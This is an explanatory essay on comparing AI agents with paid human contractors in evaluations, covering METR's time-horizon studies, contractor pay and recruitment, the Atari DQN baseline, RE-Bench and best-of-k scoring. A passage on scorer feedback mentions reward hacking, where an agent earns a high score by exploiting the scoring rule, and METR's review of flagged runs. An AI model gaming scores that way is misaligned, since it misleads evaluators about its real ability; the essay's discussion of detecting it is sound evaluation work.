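# Comparing AI agents with paid human contractors on the same tasks

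## What a human baseline is and what it is for

A human baseline is a record of how people did on tasks that evaluators also give to an AI system. Evaluators pay for these records because a system's score is hard to interpret on its own. If a system solves 60% of a set of programming tasks, a reader does not know whether a working programmer would solve a third of them or all of them, or whether the work would take that programmer ten minutes or a week.

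Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe a typical case in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They worked mostly at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. One of their tasks is to write a Python script that converts data files from one format to another. The instructions leave out the conversion rules, which have to be worked out from example files. A software professional is paid to attempt the task in a computer environment that the evaluators have set up. When the professional submits a script, a scoring program gives it a score between 0 and 1. The AI system gets the same instructions, environment and scoring program.

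The evaluators keep the person's result and time taken, along with a recording of the screen and sound to check for cheating. For the AI system, they keep the results of about eight separate runs, which together give a success rate. Kwa and colleagues list this task's length as 56 minutes of human time, regardless of how long the AI took.

An *agent* is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal, such as reading a file, running a command, looking at the output and trying again. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and turns. Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, are scaffolds, and researchers use others mainly for testing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators choose a scaffold for each new model by trying it on a small practice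 set of tasks. A score therefore measures the performance of a model and a scaffold together.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Scoring is *automatic* when a program rather than a person judges the result, for instance by running software tests. Automatic scoring is easy to repeat and applies the same rule to people and agents, but it limits which tasks can be included. Kwa and colleagues point out that solutions must be in a form the program can check, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments.

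A *contractor* is a person evaluators pay by the hour or by the task to produce a baseline. Contractors usually know the trade but not the project. They lack *context*, which is what an experienced employee knows but the task description omits, such as where earlier bugs in the same program came from or whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch to a thorough repair. For this reason, METR likens the people its task times are based on to new hires and freelancers.

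A human baseline can answer only a fairly narrow question. *AgenticVBench* (2026), a benchmark of video post-production work, says its baseline shows how trained editors score on the same tasks under the same scoring rules, and warns against reading it as the most that people could do. The editors did only some of the 100 tasks, because human editing is slow and expensive, and they worked in their ordinary editing environment rather than the agent's scaffold. Many agent benchmarks have no human baseline. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which calls such baselines rare, includes one with two people per task, but they could use an AI coding assistant, so a human baseline does not always measure unaided work.

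### A bar, a unit of difficulty and a price

The simplest use of a human baseline is as a score for agents to beat, either a success rate or an average score. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Buildrix*, survey the baselines of well-known agent benchmarks. On WebArena, where the tasks are errands on websites, graduate students succeeded 78% of the time. On GAIA, a set of questions that call for tools, human respondents got 92% right. An agent that scored 85% on both would beat the human baseline only on WebArena.

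Evaluators also use human time as a unit of difficulty. They label each task with the time a skilled person needs for it, then look at how an agent's success rate falls as that time increases. From this they estimate the agent's *time horizon*, the task length at which they predict it will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. The time horizon is measured in human time, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can keep working. As METR explains, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour task may take an agent much less than two hours.

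Human pay provides a price to compare with the agent's computing bill. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gathered 100 office tasks from practitioners for *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, a benchmark from the Chinese company Baidu, and gave each a time and an estimated market price. The average task took people 2.32 hours and was priced at $6.86, or about $3 an hour. The team recorded those prices in yuan, and the same hours would cost far more in most rich countries, so a price baseline, unlike a time baseline, is tied to a particular labour market.

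Conclusions about the same agent can differ depending on which of these uses the baseline serves. Suppose a firm wants to merge three years of invoices into one spreadsheet and flag every mismatch. Ten contractors each spend four hours on the task at $50 an hour, or $200 per attempt, and nine succeed. An agent makes ten attempts at $5 each and succeeds in six.

The agent falls well short of the bar, at 60% against 90%. The same result looks impressive when human time is the measure, because the agent gets a four-hour task right more often than not. The agent also seems much cheaper, at about $8 per correct spreadsheet against about $222 for the contractor. But the $8 figure holds only if somebody can tell the correct spreadsheets from the faulty ones for free. If nobody checks, and a faulty spreadsheet costs the firm $1,000 in wrong payments, the average attempt costs $405 with the agent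 and $300 with the contractor, so the firm should hire the contractor.

Published results show much the same split, with people scoring higher and models working faster. On Zhou and colleagues' office tasks, people scored 27.79 and the best model scored 17.91, but every model was cheaper and faster than the people. Jiang and colleagues compared six models with engineers on eight building engineering projects, such as forecasting occupancy or calibrating a model of a building's heat flows. Given clarified task descriptions, the agents averaged 78 points out of 100 and the engineers 84. An agent run took 9 minutes and cost $0.58 on average, while the engineers reported working 8 to 160 hours per project.

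Jiang and colleagues also report a success rate of 79% for the agents and 100% for the engineers. They accepted a project into the benchmark only after confirming that the engineer's own result met every passing threshold, so no engineer in the comparison could have failed. The 100% shows that the work is possible, but it doesn't measure how often a second engineer, with no prior knowledge of the project, would succeed from the same description.

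### The Atari precedent

Researchers were scoring AI systems against a paid person well before the current kind of agent existed. In 2015 a team at Google DeepMind published the deep Q-network, or DQN, a program that learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, from the screen image and the game score. Raw scores from different games do not average sensibly. Thirty points is a respectable result in Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, and worse than random button-pressing in Space Invaders. So Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, put every game on a common scale:

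100 × (agent score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play scores 0% on this scale and the human scores 100%. In Breakout, random play averaged 1.7 points and the human 30.5, so an agent with 16.1 points would score 50%.

The human was one professional games tester, who used the same emulator as the program, without sound, and could not pause, save or reload. After about two hours of practice on a game, the tester played around 20 rounds of at most five minutes each, and the average score became the 100% mark. Mnih and colleagues counted 75% or more as human level, which DQN reached on 29 of the 49 games. Two of the team, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), described this result to a general audience in *From Pixels to Actions* as more than 75% of the level of a professional human player.

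*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) calls the tester's scores a "beginner" baseline and proposes setting 100% at the registered world records instead. On the original scale, where the tester's score is 100%, the records have a median of about 4,400%. The Breakout record of 864 points comes to nearly 3,000%. In Space Invaders, the tester averaged 1,669 points and the record was 621,535, or roughly 40,500%. Rainbow, a successor of DQN, had a median of about 200% on the original scale, but the same program's published scores gave a median of 4.2% on the new one.

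Earlier evidence pointed the same way. In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues paid online crowd workers $2 plus a bonus to play one of four Atari games they had never played before. In three of the four games, players reached the tester's level within 15 minutes. The comparison somewhat favors the newcomers, because the researchers plotted each player's best score so far against the tester's average.

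The records also have problems as a baseline. A record is the best result anyone has registered, while the tester's figure is one person's average. Record-holders played for hours, and Toromanoff and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could have reached such scores in 30 minutes, let alone in the tester's five, so they removed the time limit for the programs. Part of the gap between the tester and the record-holders is therefore due to playing time rather than skill.

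The formula also distorts results because it divides by the gap between the human's score and random play's, so a small gap produces very large percentages. For Video Pinball, Toromanoff and colleagues list a tester's score of 17,668, fewer than 2,000 points above random play's 15,721, and a record of over 89 million. The formula converts that record to more than four million per cent. This one game accounts for about four fifths of the 99,300% mean they report for the records across 58 games, which is a good reason to look at their median instead.

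Programs soon far outscored the tester. In Alien, the program in *Agent57* (2020) averaged 297,638 points, compared with the tester's 7,128 and the record of 251,916 in the 2019 list. In Breakout, though, it averaged 790, which was below the record. *GDI* (2021) adopted the record-based scale, arguing that a program is superhuman only if it beats the best human. Even so, the older baseline, which comes from one person playing each game for a few hours, is still in use after more than a decade. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) takes the tester's averages from 2015 as fixed reference values, and *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports results on a scale from random play to a human reference.

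Much of the Atari dispute was about whether the comparison was fair, including who the human was, how much practice and time that person had, and how the scale affected the numbers. Every contractor baseline raises the same issues, along with pay, tools and context. Even a fair comparison leaves open what an equal result shows about what the human and the agent can each do next. DQN had about 38 days' worth of play on each game before its test, while the human tester had two hours of practice, so the two could reach the same score after learning very differently. Similarly, a contractor and an agent may both hand in a working script after approaching the task in different ways.

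## Who the human is: recruiting, paying and motivating contractors

What "human level" means depends on which humans the evaluator picks. For a set of programming tasks, an evaluator could hire crowd workers for a few dollars, freelancers from an online marketplace, specialists with years in the field, or the engineers who wrote the code. Each group would set a different standard and take a different amount of time.

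Benchmark teams use quite different criteria to hire "experts". Some hire them to write or grade tasks rather than to produce baselines, but they recruit in the same labour markets. *ExpertQA* (2023), a set of questions from specialist fields, recruited 484 people through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific and paid them $15 an hour. It counted anyone with a formal education in a field and three years' work in it as an expert. *UpBench* (2025) hired only Upwork freelancers with a 100% job satisfaction score and one of the site's top-rated badges. *Xpertbench* (2026) relied more on credentials, and its contributors hold 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences between them. Experience, client ratings and licences are all indirect evidence that somebody can do a particular task.

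In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), Rein, a researcher at METR, says METR wants to time people who would normally do the work. He rejects a random sample because people picked off the street don't do this work in real life, so their times would be uninteresting.

Filan objected that this hides part of what makes a task hard. A simple differential equation might take someone who can solve it a couple of minutes, about as long as multiplying 67 by 34 by hand, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein agreed, and said that METR leaves expertise out on purpose. Models already answer science questions that few people can, but do badly on easier tasks with many steps. METR hopes that the time qualified people take tracks the number of steps in a task better than the knowledge it requires. A two-hour task on METR's scale may therefore need years of training that the two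 hours do not include.

### METR's contractor pool

METR's original time horizon study used three sets of tasks. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research engineering tasks of eight hours each. SWAA consists of 66 single steps that take seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password.

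Kwa and colleagues used over 800 human attempts at these tasks, totalling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, and in 236 of 249 on the very short SWAA tasks. The researchers had no baseline for 21 HCAST tasks and estimated the time themselves.

The people who did the tasks had about five years of relevant experience on average, with the software engineers having more than the machine learning and cybersecurity specialists. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR's own employees, rather than contractors, did the SWAA tasks, using a web app built for precise timing. The usual set-up adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds to each attempt, which hardly matters for an hour-long task but would exceed the length of a two-second one.

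The paper that introduced HCAST, which the writer Nathan Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, reports 563 attempts by 140 people. METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks. They typically had more than three years' experience or a degree from a top-100 university.

METR also advertised on a New Zealand website for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about risks from AI. The notice, *Contractor Software Engineers*, offered remote work to people anywhere in the world. Applicants did not need formal credentials if they could do a paid sample task, which METR expected to take between 15 minutes and eight hours. A sample task tests ability more directly than a degree or a client rating because it resembles the work itself.

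METR staff then matched people to tasks by hand, which sometimes failed. Rein gave Filan the example of a well-qualified contractor who has never used a tool the task depends on. The HCAST paper, as Witkin quotes it, also acknowledges that some people got tasks only loosely related to their expertise, which may have made them look worse than they would at work.

### Hourly pay, bonuses and the option to quit

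The HCAST contractors earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses worth another $25 to $150 an hour. METR's notice offered a base rate of $100 and described how the bonuses worked. A contractor who completed a task received $50 times the average hours contractors spent on it. The fastest to complete it received another $100 times that average. On tasks with a continuous score, the larger bonus went to the highest scorer instead. If nobody succeeded, the contractors split the bonus evenly.

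Suppose contractors take four hours on average over a task. At the $100 rate, the rules produce roughly the following pay:

| Outcome | Hours worked | Total pay | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds, fastest of all | 3 | $900 | $300 |
| Succeeds at average speed | 4 | $600 | $150 |
| Succeeds slowly | 6 | $800 | $133 |
| Works to the end and fails | 4 | $400 | $100 |
| Gives up early | 1 | $100 | $100 |

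Witkin thinks hourly pay is about the worst choice for a study that measures time. Only one person per task wins the speed bonus, so an average contractor earns more by going slowly. In the table, a slow success does pay $200 more in total than an average one, but it pays less per hour. A contractor with another task waiting therefore does better to finish, collect the success bonus and start again, while one with no other work has a reason to go slowly.

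Kwa and colleagues worry about the opposite problem. They write that their scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. At the rates in the notice, leaving aside the speed bonus, a contractor with a 20% chance of success can expect about $110 an hour, and one with an 80% chance about $140, so it makes sense to drop a task after an hour of getting nowhere. Rein told Filan that people also stop because they are bored or because the computer environment breaks, which is partly why METR treats a failure as much weaker evidence than a success.

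The incentive to linger lengthens the recorded times, while the incentive to drop hard tasks shortens them, because METR computes task lengths from successful attempts only. The published times don't show which effect is larger. Finding out would take an experiment in which similar people do the same tasks under different pay rules.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), which compared research ideas from people and from language models, used a different payment rule. Its 43 participants each had three months to turn an idea into a finished experiment. They earned $20 an hour plus $600 for completing the project, which they could keep and develop into a paper. Projects took around 100 hours on average, so the bonus added only about $6 an hour, and it rewarded people for finishing but gave them no reason to work faster. This arrangement suits a study of quality, but a study of speed would need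 to change it, because Witkin's objection still applies in full to an hourly rate with no reward for speed.

The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how much contractors' motivation could matter. It uses an unusual time horizon, based on where a model's success curve crosses that of METR's contractors. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with the contractors. But if better-motivated people did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the model's horizon would fall to 35.9 minutes. METR's standard horizon is less sensitive to such changes because it depends on how long successful contractors took, not on how often contractors failed.

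### When reported hours determine the pay

The tasks without baselines had a different incentive problem. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the pseudonymous abstractapplic (2025) describes having to recruit and manage a playtester, someone who tries out a new task to check that it works. METR paid both of them more if the playtester reported more hours. No contractor completed the task successfully, so those hours became METR's main evidence for the task's length.

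The contributor vouches for their own honesty and the playtester's, but remains uneasy about the arrangement. The resulting numbers look odd because METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 hours for the hard version.

To see how much this mattered, abstractapplic rebuilt METR's analysis without the estimated tasks. The forecast barely changed, with AI systems still reaching month-long tasks before 2030. abstractapplic suggests that METR may have corrected its estimates well, or that most of the estimated tasks were so hard that no model had solved them. In the second case, errors in the estimated lengths would affect the forecast little at first, but more as models improved.

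Two members of the METR team replied in the comments. Kwa said the team had built as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable, because good tasks are very expensive to make. Kwa also wished that every task had a baseline. Megan Kinniment was most confident in the team's claim that some exponential trend exists, less confident in the exact doubling time, and least confident in the exact time horizons. Neither addressed the fact that METR had paid people more for reporting more hours.

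Models have since improved a great deal. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Kwa reports a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, against under two hours for the best model in the original study. Most of the longer tasks have no baselines, and Kwa passes on a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that if METR has consistently misjudged their length, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. The contributor's rerun cannot settle that question because it was done when the best models were weaker.

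### Contractors and maintainers on the same issues

Even a skilled, honest and well-paid contractor starts without the context that an employee has. Kwa and colleagues measured the effect on their own code. They took five recent issues (requests for a fix or a change) from an internal METR repository. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, which they split, making six jobs in total. They recorded how long the maintainers, the staff who look after the code, took on each job, and they have contractor times for four.

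The maintainers also scored the work as they would a colleague's. A score of 1 meant they could accept it as it was, 0.75 that they could accept it despite small flaws, 0.25 that it needed minor changes first, and 0 that it needed a fundamental rewrite.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 0.25 |
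| 9, second job | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. The lowest ratio, from issue 8, understates the gap because the contractor's work still needed changes after 113 minutes. For issue 9, the contractor worked on a slightly different version of the task.

The gap between contractors and maintainers may be better measured in minutes than as a ratio. The contractors took between 64 and 93 minutes longer on every issue, whether the maintainer needed 5 minutes or 20. That looks more like a fixed delay of an hour or so for learning how the project fits together than like working 15 times more slowly. Over a full day's work, such a delay would make little difference. One of the remaining jobs took a maintainer 235 minutes and would have been a good test, but it has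 no contractor time.

A second small check fits this reading. The annotators of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects, had estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four issues from the "under 15 minutes" group. Two issues labelled as one to four hours took between two and three hours, within the estimate. Unfamiliarity with the code added a lot of time on the short jobs but made no visible difference on the long ones. All this rests on a handful of attempts, so the amount of time it adds is very uncertain.

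The team also ran three AI models from 2024 on the repository issues. The models' success rates roughly matched what METR would expect from the contractors' times, but fitted the maintainers' times badly. Issue 11, which asked for simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. The models failed it in about 30 runs, although a five-minute job should have been easy for them. The failures are easier to explain by the contractor's time, since a job of that length was near or beyond the models' limit.

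This supports METR's advice to read its task lengths as the time a newcomer would need. It doesn't show that the models and the contractors found the same things difficult. The contractors often didn't know the project's tools, and one asked "what is DVC?" (a program for tracking data). The models knew the tools but struggled to work in a large, real codebase.

Dividing all of METR's task times by 5 or 18 would overcorrect, because METR designed its HCAST tasks to need little context, while the repository issues were ordinary staff work. The task times still include some overhead. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Across the sample, contractors spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things such as how to forward a network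 port. Removing a quarter of a four-hour time would leave three hours, a much smaller correction than dividing by 5 or 18.

METR's contractors are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes the recorded times shorter than a typical professional's. METR's Kwa adds that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still. So a two-hour label can overstate the time for a top engineer or a maintainer who already knows the project, and understate it for an average engineer who is new to it.

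### Is the sample good enough?

Witkin argues that METR's baselines are too poor to support any conclusion. By Witkin's count, each HCAST task has about three successful attempts, often by the same few people, and nearly all the people who made them came from one organisation's social circle. Witkin says one can't generalise from this group to software engineers, let alone to the "humans" in METR's public summaries. Witkin also cites the hourly pay and the slow contractors in the repository test, and concludes that the task times are inflated, making the models look more capable than they are.

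Much of this is right. METR itself now says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need. Rein argues well for choosing qualified people over a random sample of humanity, but recruiting through a professional network doesn't produce a random sample of those qualified people.

The best reply is that if every task time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon shrinks by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. Witkin answers that the errors are unlikely to be uniform, because very short tasks can't get much shorter, while a real specialist might finish a long task in a fraction of the contractor's time. In that case the true range of task lengths is narrower than METR's, and progress has been slower.

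In METR's 2026 note, Kwa argues that even errors of this kind would not matter much, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. In the original study, measured horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, a factor of 3,300, or about 11.7 doublings. Suppose contractors took five times too long on the long tasks and exactly the right time on the short ones. The true horizon of o3 would then be 22 minutes, and the rise would be a factor of 660, or about 9.4 doublings. The doubling time would be only about 25% longer, nearly nine months instead of seven.

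The limited evidence on uneven errors also points away from Witkin's conclusion. In both of METR's small checks, unfamiliarity inflated the times for short jobs most. Correcting for that would widen the range of task lengths and make progress look faster. Progress did look faster when Kwa and colleagues replaced contractor times with the SWE-bench annotators' estimates, which assume some familiarity with the code. For models released around 2024, the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks. But those checks were about knowing the project, while Witkin is mostly concerned with knowing the specialty, and METR has not timed specialists against its usual contractors on the longest tasks.

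Witkin is also correct that METR's published error bars ignore uncertainty in the human times. The researchers calculated them by resampling tasks and model runs while holding the task lengths fixed. In a separate test, Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task length by a random factor based on the observed spread of human times, and the forecast hardly changed. They also tried using only the contractors they trusted most, or only the best or the worst time for each task, and report that the results largely held up. These tests deal well with random scatter but can't detect a bias that all the contractors share, such as a common reason to work slowly.

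In the comments at Transformer, which published the article, one reader objected that the graph must carry some information. Witkin replied that people shouldn't update on it at all, while granting that it is decent evidence of AI getting better at software engineering. That reply seems too strong, because an error would have to be very large, and grow steadily with task length, to erase a rise of several thousand times. Witkin's case is much stronger against individual figures. Three attempts by people in one network cannot show whether a task takes "humans" two hours or five, so a claim that some model has a five-hour horizon is uncertain for the same reason.

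### What evaluators should disclose

Readers can have arguments like these only if evaluators say who their human participants were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, recommends that developers who use a human baseline report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also report the human results, the conditions and resources participants had, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible, and offer another point of reference.

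Practice fell somewhat short of this standard in 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares three reports on leading models from that spring with the standard and finds noticeable gaps. It suggests that developers could close many of them with little effort by copying each other's best habits and using the standard as a checklist.

METR discloses most of these details about its contractors, but they are spread across two papers and a job notice. Its pay rules turned out to matter as much as the contractors' qualifications. Witkin could object to the hourly rate only because METR had published it, and the worry about abandoned tasks comes from METR's own account of its bonuses.

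## What counts as the same task for a person and a model

The usual advice is to test people and AI systems under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes comparing AI systems with a broad sample of adults, recommends giving both the same instructions, worked examples, response format and external tools. METR generally follows this rule.

Giving people and models the same rules is a sensible default, but it doesn't guarantee a fair test. They start with different knowledge and work at different speeds, so a rule that hardly affects one can badly handicap the other.

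### Performance and competence

A dispute about grammar shows how much test conditions can matter. In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb "are" must agree with "keys", not with the nearer nouns. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues reported that people handled difficult nested sentences better than language models did.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes how Andrew Lampinen re-examined a comparison of people and language models on nested sentences. The people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback before the test, while the models had received no preparation. To make up for this, Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts. The models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had faced.

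Those models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but the problem with the comparison remains. The examples probably showed the models what the task was, as the training had done for the people, rather than teaching them the grammar, since a few sentences seem far too little for that.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) describes the general problem in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. *Competence* is what a system knows or can do, and *performance* is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They have some grasp of gravity, but poor control of their hands hides it.

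Firestone proposes putting the same limits on people and programs, and gives examples from image recognition. Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a program mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers made programs process pictures through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to fool them also made the cat look more like a dog to people. In another case, programs labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The programs could only pick from a fixed list of labels, and people who had to pick from the same list chose the same labels as the programs more often than by chance.

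A fair test sometimes requires treating subjects differently. Psychologists who study how rewards affect learning give rats water and adults money, because money does not work as a reward for rats.

Fair conditions can also confirm that a difference is real. The image networks of the time struggled to learn to judge whether two shapes were the same. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and on one problem people needed six examples while the best network was still near chance after a million. Firestone concludes that the test did not cause this gap.

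How far evaluators should follow this advice depends on what they want to know. Firestone asks whether machines process information as people do, and treats building useful machines as a separate engineering question. A firm that wants its invoices merged has the same problem whether the agent lacks the ability or its scaffold can't open the file. Evaluators should therefore remove such obstacles when testing ability, but keep any that the real job would involve when testing usefulness.

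Researchers also tend to apply the distinction in only one direction. Millière and Rathkopf point out that researchers readily suspect a model of succeeding without competence, but accept its failures as evidence that it lacks competence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* adds that critics often score machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. A recorded human baseline guards against overestimating people, but not against misreading a model's failures.

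### From instructions to feedback

Identical instructions can still be clearer to one side. In one run that Kwa and colleagues examined, GPT-4o took a question about the tallest building in the world in 1972 to mean the tallest one completed that year. Few people would read it that way. The two sides may also have different goals. METR's contractors get a bonus for speed, whereas its agents only work within a limit. This difference is reasonable for measuring task length, but it would be unfair to people in a comparison of quality.

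*Practice* is harder to equalise. An evaluator can give both sides the same warm-up examples, but engineers also adapt the scaffold to the model beforehand. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks per model getting good results from o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a separate set of practice tasks. Contractors get no such help, but those who do several tasks get used to the environment, while every agent run starts afresh.

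For *tools*, identical treatment means the same computer environment and software. In METR's original study, a worker could solve every HCAST task by editing text through a command line. This probably suits models better than people who normally work in graphical programs. The video editors in AgenticVBench instead used their ordinary software, which is closer to giving each side a task suited to it.

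Equal *internet access* helps people more than models, because people have to look up much of what a model already learned in training. METR gives fewer lookups as one reason why agents are faster. But open access also lets either side find a published solution, so *AppSci-Bench* barred the people doing its tasks from opening the benchmark's own repository. A ban on browsing cannot remove a solution that a model saw in training, so METR keeps most of its tasks private.

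The same time limit lets an agent take far more steps than a person. Evaluators usually also limit an agent's tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Most of the models Kwa and colleagues tested stopped improving well before they reached their token limit, so a longer deadline would have helped them little. But a tight token limit can hide ability. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments in which the same model did better on difficult mathematics when it could write out more reasoning before answering.

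The *number of attempts* can further bias a comparison. METR's success rate, now based on six runs per task, doesn't rise just because the agent gets more tries. Reporting only the best of the six would favor the agent unless people also got six attempts. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real scientific requests, gives each model a single attempt and notes that its scores don't show what the models could achieve with more turns.

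Feedback from the scorer should go to both the person and the agent, or to neither. Frequent feedback is likely to help agents more, because they can try many variants in the time a person needs for one. It also makes it easier to get a high score by exploiting the scoring rule without doing the intended work, which is called *reward hacking*. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review.

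Withholding feedback can be just as uneven. Kwa and colleagues found that the models they tested, the newest from early 2025, often could not determine whether their solution was right without a test to run. Two of the tasks those models did worst on, relative to task length, involved guessing a hidden function when it was important to use few probes. AppSci-Bench offers a useful compromise by letting human participants check that their program connected properly to the evaluation. This prevents a technical slip from ruining an attempt without revealing how good the solution is.

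### RE-Bench at two, eight and 32 hours

On RE-Bench, a research engineering benchmark from 2024, whether people or models score higher can depend on the time limit and the number of attempts. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), the benchmark draws on 71 eight-hour attempts by more than 60 human experts. The experts came from the same pool as the HCAST contractors, but they had a fixed eight hours to get the highest score they could, rather than racing to a target.

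Kwa and colleagues describe the seven tasks:

| Task | What the worker has to do | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speed up a script that trains a language model further, without changing what it does | Running time |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write fast code for a calculation on a graphics chip | Running time |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose internal table of word representations is scrambled | Error in predicting text |
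| Scaling Law Experiment | Choose the size and training length of a model, using only trial runs less than a fiftieth as large | Error in predicting text, plus error in the worker's own forecast |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a text-prediction model without certain basic operations, such as division | Error in predicting text |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn a small, old language model into a good chatbot | Share of comparisons won, as judged by another model |
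| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Get GPT-3.5 to solve competition problems in the programming language Rust | Share of 175 problems solved |

The RE-Bench team put these measures on a common scale, much like the Atari one:

(score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

The worker's starting code scores 0, and a reference solution prepared in advance scores 1. Human results don't set this scale, so people can average well below 1, and anyone who beats the reference solution scores above 1.

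Stanford HAI reports that with a total time budget of two hours, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the human experts. At eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which were leading models in 2024.

On the two speed tasks, a score four times as high can mean a script that is only twice as fast, because the tasks score the logarithm of the running time. Suppose the starting script takes 1,000 seconds and the reference solution takes 100. A worker who cuts the running time to 800 seconds scores about 0.10, and one who cuts it to 400 seconds scores about 0.40.

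In the 32-hour result, the time budget is the time limit per run multiplied by the number of attempts. People worked in eight-hour attempts, so the human result is the best of four attempts, not one expert's work over four days. An agent could use the same budget for 64 half-hour runs.

RE-Bench attributes the change in ranking to people having "better returns to time". That explains the change between two and eight hours well, because the same person keeps working. Beyond eight hours, the human score rises because the evaluators pick the best of several attempts. Experts differ in skill and in the ideas they try, so the best of four attempts may be much better than the average. Repeated runs of one model are probably more alike. RE-Bench therefore doesn't show how much a single expert would gain from another 24 hours.

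METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) instead ranks the model against the experts by percentile. With eight hours per task, DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as an expert at the 24th percentile did in the same time. A percentile avoids the trouble with ratios, but this one is rough because there were only about ten human attempts per task.

The 2024 ranking is now out of date. For its time horizons, METR counts an RE-Bench run as a success if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists success rates from METR's logs: 1% for o1-preview, 9% for the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its results in February 2026.

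### Many short runs or one long one

Taking the best of several attempts is called *best-of-k*, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs, because the chance that all eight fail is 0.8^8, or about 17%.

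Splitting a time budget into separate attempts suits agents because evaluators can start eight runs at once, and mistakes in one run don't carry over to the others. People remember their first attempt when they begin the second, so eight independent human attempts require eight people. A person usually does better with one long attempt, in which early work helps later. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Eight separate one-hour attempts at such a task are less useful than eight continuous hours.

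The formula is also too optimistic when success depends mostly on the task. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its overall success rate was about 50%, the formula would give a more than 99% chance of at least one success in eight runs. But more runs would probably help little on the tasks it always failed, so the true figure is likely to be nearer two thirds.

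Even when the 83% is right, it is only the chance that at least one of the eight runs is good. Somebody still has to find a good run, and picking one of the eight at random succeeds only 20% of the time. Suppose a checker accepts every good run and one in ten bad runs, and the firm uses the first run the checker accepts. The firm then gets a correct result about 66% of the time, a faulty one about 27% of the time, and nothing the rest of the time.

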